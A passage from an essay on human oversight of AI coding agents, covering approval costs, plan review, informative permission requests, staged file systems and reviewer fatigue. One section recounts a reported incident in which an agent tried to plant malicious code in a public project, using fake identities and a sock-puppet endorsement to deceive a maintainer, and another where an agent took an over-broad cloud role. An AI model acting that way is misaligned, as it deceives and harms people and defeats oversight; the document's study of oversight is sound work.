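| Expected cost of blocking it | 2 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| Expected cost of the automatic check | 0.2 minutes | 15 hours |
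| Expected cost of escalating it | 1.1 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The automatic check is best for the routine command, and a person is best for the deletion, but only if they know the facts and take the time to review it. If the reviewer caught only 17 per cent of dangerous deletions, escalating the deletion would lose about 17 hours, more than the automatic check and far more than blocking. In this example, asking a reviewer is better than forbidding the agent to delete the records only if the reviewer catches at least 82 per cent of dangerous deletions.

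In Claude Code, a team can require human approval for such actions with an ask rule, which produces a prompt even in auto mode and bypass mode. The list of ask rules should be short. If ten developers each get two of these prompts a week and spend five minutes on each, the whole team spends less than two hours a week on them. If the list grows until each developer gets 40 a day, spending five minutes on each would take every developer more than three hours a day, and reviewers would soon go back to approving at a glance.

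## Designing requests and working conditions for careful review

A team that has cut its human approvals to a few a week has time to put some work into each one. It can improve what the request shows and make sure that the reviewer is able to say no.

### Plans and permission prompts

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users review plans more carefully. If that is right, a team could improve its oversight by replacing many prompts with one plan approval.

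But the same amount of scrutiny could produce both numbers. Suppose users object to 3 per cent of the individual choices an agent makes. A permission prompt contains one choice, so they refuse 3 per cent of prompts. A plan to move a web shop's orders to a new database could easily contain 16 choices. If those choices are independent, the chance that users object to at least one is 39 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

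Most of these objections probably concern taste or scope, such as an unfamiliar library or too many changed files, rather than danger. The 39 per cent figure shows that people read plans closely enough to have opinions about them, and there is no similar evidence for permission prompts. But the figure doesn't show that people would notice a missing backup. A team can test whether they would by planting that kind of flaw in a few plans, as it would plant dangerous commands in a seeded test.

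Even careful approval of a plan leaves the agent's later actions unexamined, and developers tend to forget this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research which found that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A developer who relies on the plan in this way is unlikely to check which database a delete command names.

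Plan approval is better suited to setting limits. A developer who is already reading the plan is in a good position to write down limits like those that helped the automatic checks so much in the test by Yang and colleagues. For the web shop, the developer could write "delete only `orders_old`, and only after the accountants have closed the quarter". The automatic check can then compare every command with that sentence, and the developer needs a prompt only for the deletion itself.

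### Rewriting an opaque prompt

The text of a command is a poor guide to its effect. Zhong and colleagues point out that many different commands can delete a file, and that the same command can do very different things depending on its arguments and context. In one of their cases, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell interprets a bare `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. A reviewer who knew about the stray file could easily have approved the command.

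Suppose the web shop's agent asks to run `python3 finish_migration.py --env prod`. The developer can see that a program will run on the live system, but not what it will do there. A better request would look like this:

| | What the reviewer reads | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Deletes the old order database | Trial run on a copy |
| Reach | 48,210 orders and 2,914 refunds; the accounting program last read them yesterday | The database and its access log |
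| Reversibility | Partly; the last backup is nine days old and lacks 1,130 orders | The backup system |
| State of the new database | 48,210 orders, no refunds | Automatic comparison of the two databases |
| Limit you set | "Delete only when everything has been copied" | The approved plan |
| Agent's reason | "The migration is complete and the old data is no longer needed" | The agent; nobody has verified it |

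A reviewer can refuse this request within seconds because the refunds are missing from the new database. The agent never opened the refunds table, so it could not have reported the gap. The software found the gap by comparing everything in the two databases, including the parts the agent had not worked on. The agent's own reason comes last because it sounds convincing but adds no evidence.

A script can behave differently in a trial run on a copy than on the live system, for instance if it reads the database address from a settings file. The request should therefore state that the effect comes from a trial. Building the comparison and connecting the backup system also takes work, which is worthwhile only for the few kinds of request that a team always sends to a person.

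Automatic checks already receive some of this information. Anthropic shows its classifier the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved changes, and the classifier looks up whether the destination is public or private before an upload. A person making the same decision needs these facts at least as much.

Showing the user's original request next to the action's effect also helps. In one internal case at Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The mismatch is obvious when the request and effect appear side by side, but easy to miss if the prompt shows only the role's name.

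The best evidence for rewriting prompts comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people made better judgments about requests when the prompt stated the action's consequence. An experimenter can make sure the stated consequence is true, but an agent writing the description will state the effect it predicts. If it has misunderstood the command, clear wording will make the mistake more convincing.

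Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that reports what a command actually did to files. The agent works on a staged version of the user's files, and the originals stay unchanged until the user accepts the result. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and return to an earlier snapshot if something went wrong. While the agent works, the system asks the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a login key.

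Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but the user could still decide on them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99 per cent) and interrupted the user less.

Staging moves most of the review to the end, when the user can see the complete result and still refuse it without any damage. But it doesn't ensure that users read the list of changes, and if the list runs to hundreds of files, they may well skim it as they skim prompts now. Staging also works only for changes to files, so it can't take back an e-mail or password that a program has already sent to somebody else.

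### What other remedies achieve

Better requests still need attentive reviewers. The table lists five ways to keep them attentive, with the best evidence for each. Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work.

| Remedy | Evidence of a gain | Time it takes | How it wears off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that change their appearance | After three weeks, students rejected 76 per cent of risky apps, against 55 per cent with a fixed design | Almost none | The rejection rate still fell, but more slowly |
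| Making reviewers commit to a view first | People relied less on wrong advice from an AI | Perhaps a minute or two per decision | Unknown |
| A second reviewer | Too little good evidence from hospitals to show a gain | About twice the reading time | The gain shrinks if each relies on the other |
| More time for each request | Radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans at their normal pace, against 16 at double speed | About five minutes per scan | Should last as long as the extra time does |
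| Rotation | Students' attention to warnings partly recovered after a day without any | Handovers, and learning each project | Attention presumably declines again in the next spell |

Changing a warning's appearance is the easiest of these. But developers see prompts far more often than the students tested by Vance and colleagues saw warnings, so the benefit could wear off within days. If every prompt varies, the reviewer also learns nothing from the variation. A team could instead reserve one unusual design for the few requests that always need a person. The reviewer then learns to associate that design with serious decisions, although the association will weaken if the team starts using it for harmless ones.

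Making reviewers commit to a view first is a form of cognitive forcing, which requires people to think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses its approval dialogue by user satisfaction is therefore likely to choose one that does little to make people think.

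Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the agent's argument works better for choices than for individual commands. Before the developer reads the agent's argument for closing the web shop during the move, the software could ask, "Would you close the shop or keep it open, and why?" Answering takes a minute or two for a plan. With 200 permission prompts a day, even 15 seconds each would add up to 50 minutes, and developers would soon type anything to dismiss the question.

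Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the agent's may not stop them from following the agent. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, analysts who had already taken a side often changed it when the agent disagreed. But a written first answer leaves a record. If a reviewer's first answers differ from the agent's half the time and the final answers almost never do, the team knows the agent is making those decisions. Forcing reviewers to wait before they answer looks less useful, since a delay didn't help people find rare targets in earlier search experiments.

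Two reviewers should catch more errors than one if they check independently. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines, but a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that this reduces errors compared with a single check. The review doesn't show that double-checking fails, but a nurse who already knows a colleague's answer is mostly confirming it, so the second check isn't independent.

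In the example of deleting the web shop's old order records, the benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two work. With one reviewer who catches 90 per cent of dangerous deletions, the expected loss is 2.3 hours per request. Adding an equally good, independent reviewer reduces it to about 45 minutes, including both people's time and the additional needless refusals. If each reviewer relaxes because of the other and catches only 70 per cent, the expected loss is 2.3 hours, the same as with one reviewer.

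A team can protect the gain by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second and giving the two different questions. One could test whether the backup restores properly while the other asks the accountants whether they still need the records. Neither can then assume that the other has done their part. The drawback is that neither answer gets a second check.

Giving reviewers more time per request has the most direct evidence, though it comes from only five radiologists. Rotating reviewers has much weaker support, and it conflicts with the reason for asking a person, which is what that person knows. The developer knows about the accountants, but a colleague who took over last week may not. Rotation therefore suits people who watch routine work better than those who decide on a few unusual actions.

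Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break or rotating them when they miss planted errors. This would avoid disrupting people who are doing well, but individual results are very noisy. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of planted errors still has a 16 per cent chance of missing any given two in a row. Several misses across a whole team would be a better trigger.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

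A visible mistake may improve reviewers' attention more than any design. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In their programming experiment, the researchers examined how long the effect of such a mistake lasts. Each round of three tasks contained one silent defect, one visible failure and one piece of correct code, in an order that varied between participants.

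Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) when the defect came straight after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that a single success was enough to make people careless again.

The samples are very small, however. The 24 results came from 12 people and the 11 results from six. For 1 in 11, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 38 per cent, and the true uncertainty is greater because most people contributed two results. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups.

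The published counts also contain a small error, which hardly affects the conclusion. The overall rate after a visible failure is given as 40 per cent, or 14 of 35 defects, but the separate counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. One of the reported significance tests matches 13 of 24, so the first count is probably 13 (54 per cent) instead of 12 (50 per cent).

A comparison with the remaining participants raises a bigger doubt. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, people resolved it 39 per cent of the time. If the shock had worn off, people who had a correct task between the failure and the defect should have returned to about that level, but they did far worse. A success straight after a failure may be especially reassuring, but it seems more likely that these six people had bad luck or hard tasks. The 39 per cent is also an imperfect baseline, because by the second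 round everyone had already seen a failure in the first.

The result is too weak to base a schedule of reminders on, but it suggests that reminders need to come at the right moment. If an agent fails visibly once in 20 requests, and dangerous requests arrive independently of those failures, only about one dangerous request in 20 will come straight after a visible failure. A reminder at the start of the day is also poorly timed, because dozens of harmless requests may come before a dangerous one. It is better for the risky request itself to include a specific reminder, such as "Does the backup include today's orders?"

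Showing people their own results may have a longer effect. Before participants learned how well their first three solutions had performed, they recognised 11 of the 15 silent defects that their checks had exposed. Afterwards they recognised 19 of 20. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", a suspicion few people would have at work. Still, telling reviewers which faults they approved last month takes little time and gives them something more specific to look for than a general warning to be careful.

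### Whether using agents weakens the reviewer

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could recognise the danger if they paid attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this ability declines. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation", in which the more a system does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what is going on. The operators are left with the rare and difficult cases, which require the most skill.

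Reviewing an agent's work can erode the knowledge needed to review it, an argument Mitchell and colleagues summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". For example, a developer who used to write a web shop's code but now reads what an agent has written may no longer know after a year how refunds work. If the agent then asks to delete old order records, the developer may not be able to tell whether refunds depend on them.

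Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the training rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next review more superficial.

The claim about skill is plausible, and some users report the same experience. A graduate student told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". But much of the evidence is either self-reports like this one or research on people who use AI to do a task rather than approve an agent's actions. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. That study can't show how well someone will review a database command after a year of working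 with agents.

In the programming experiment, better Python programmers resolved more silent defects, which fits the claim that reviewing requires skill in the underlying work. Experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference. If heavy use had badly damaged people's ability to review, the experienced users should have done worse. This is only modest evidence against such damage, because an experiment with 36 participants could have missed a moderate effect, and people who use agents a lot may have been better programmers to begin with.

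One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This explains why reviewing agents' actions is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The best way to settle the question would be to test the same reviewers over a year or more, with some of them regularly doing the underlying work by hand.

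Mitchell and colleagues recommend that everyone who reviews practise working without an agent. One day a month is about 5 per cent of a developer's working days, and the output lost depends on how much less the developer gets done without the agent. Since nobody knows how quickly the skill fades, a large team could begin with half of its reviewers and compare the two groups' catch rates after six months.

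Another proposal is to have requests reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from approval. A developer who wants to finish the web shop move on Friday has a reason to believe that the old records can be deleted. The person who would have to restore the data has a reason to doubt it, and so will read the request more carefully even when the expected damage is the same.

A separate reviewer who would be held responsible for damage but loses nothing from a delay may refuse even safe requests. The reviewer may also know less about the task than the developer who started it. A reasonable arrangement is to use separate reviewers only for actions that could do large and permanent damage, let the developer explain the task to them, and count needless refusals as well as missed dangers.

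### A malicious change that people stopped

Several of these conditions combined in an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a cyber security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally prevent misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

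In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the change.

The maintainer had more to go on than the code and the agent's description. AISI reports that a member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows a public warning, in the same discussion, that the change contained malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to post an endorsement timed to look like independent feedback.

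The false endorsement almost persuaded the person who gave the warning. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas who did not realise he was arguing with an AI. He began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts contradicted him, but then ran the code in isolation, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer reached the same conclusion and closed the request.

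Evidence about what the code did settled the question after argument had only confused it. The person who gave the warning also had nothing to gain from the change, which the maintainer had the authority to reject. A team that counts approvals without knowing who gave them would have recorded the second account as an independent reviewer. Even the isolated test carried some risk because, according to the technical report, the agent briefly had access to the tester's environment.

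The case is encouraging, but it differs from everyday approval. People are more suspicious of a change from a stranger than of the fortieth request in an afternoon from their own agent. In another case, an agent kept answering objections to its faulty patches for Linux software with plausible justifications until a maintainer gave in and merged one. AISI concluded that the margin was narrow in several cases and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

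### What the organisation owes its reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make some of these working conditions a legal duty, because it requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and override or reverse them. They must also remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong.

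Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment delayed the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The oversight duties did not change. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. In its timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Parliament also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

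Under the EU AI Act, an agent that screens job applicants is generally high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that edits a web shop's code does not fall into this category merely because it acts by itself. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires the organisation using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. The Act does not specify how long reviewers should have for each decision, so an organisation could satisfy the wording and still give them too little time.

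Nobody can examine every action when an agent takes hundreds of steps in a task. Under Singapore's model framework for AI agents, organisations should define checkpoints for human approval, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour by the agent. This is more realistic than requiring approval for every action, if the organisation also plans for the work these checkpoints create.

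If a reviewer gets ten approval requests a week, and each takes five minutes to read and another five to get back to interrupted work, the manager has to free 100 minutes a week by removing other work. The team should also decide in advance what happens when more requests arrive than the reviewer can handle. If the action is irreversible, the agent should wait for approval.

An organisation can't rely on reviewers to say when a request is beyond their competence. The less experienced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed more silent defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Seeded tests can show which kinds of request a group of reviewers handles well. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may refuse anything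 unusual to protect their scores.

Reviewers have the authority to refuse when their refusals take effect and don't count against them. A manager can check how often somebody overrules refusals, and whether refusing more makes reviewers miss their own targets. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing targets that penalize careful review. Reviewers also need to be able to answer "I can't tell" instead of yes or no. The software should treat this answer as a temporary refusal and return the request with a question, such as whether the refunds are in the backup. Without this option, a reviewer who doesn't understand a request has to either approve it or hold up a colleague's work on a vague suspicion, and approving is usually easier.
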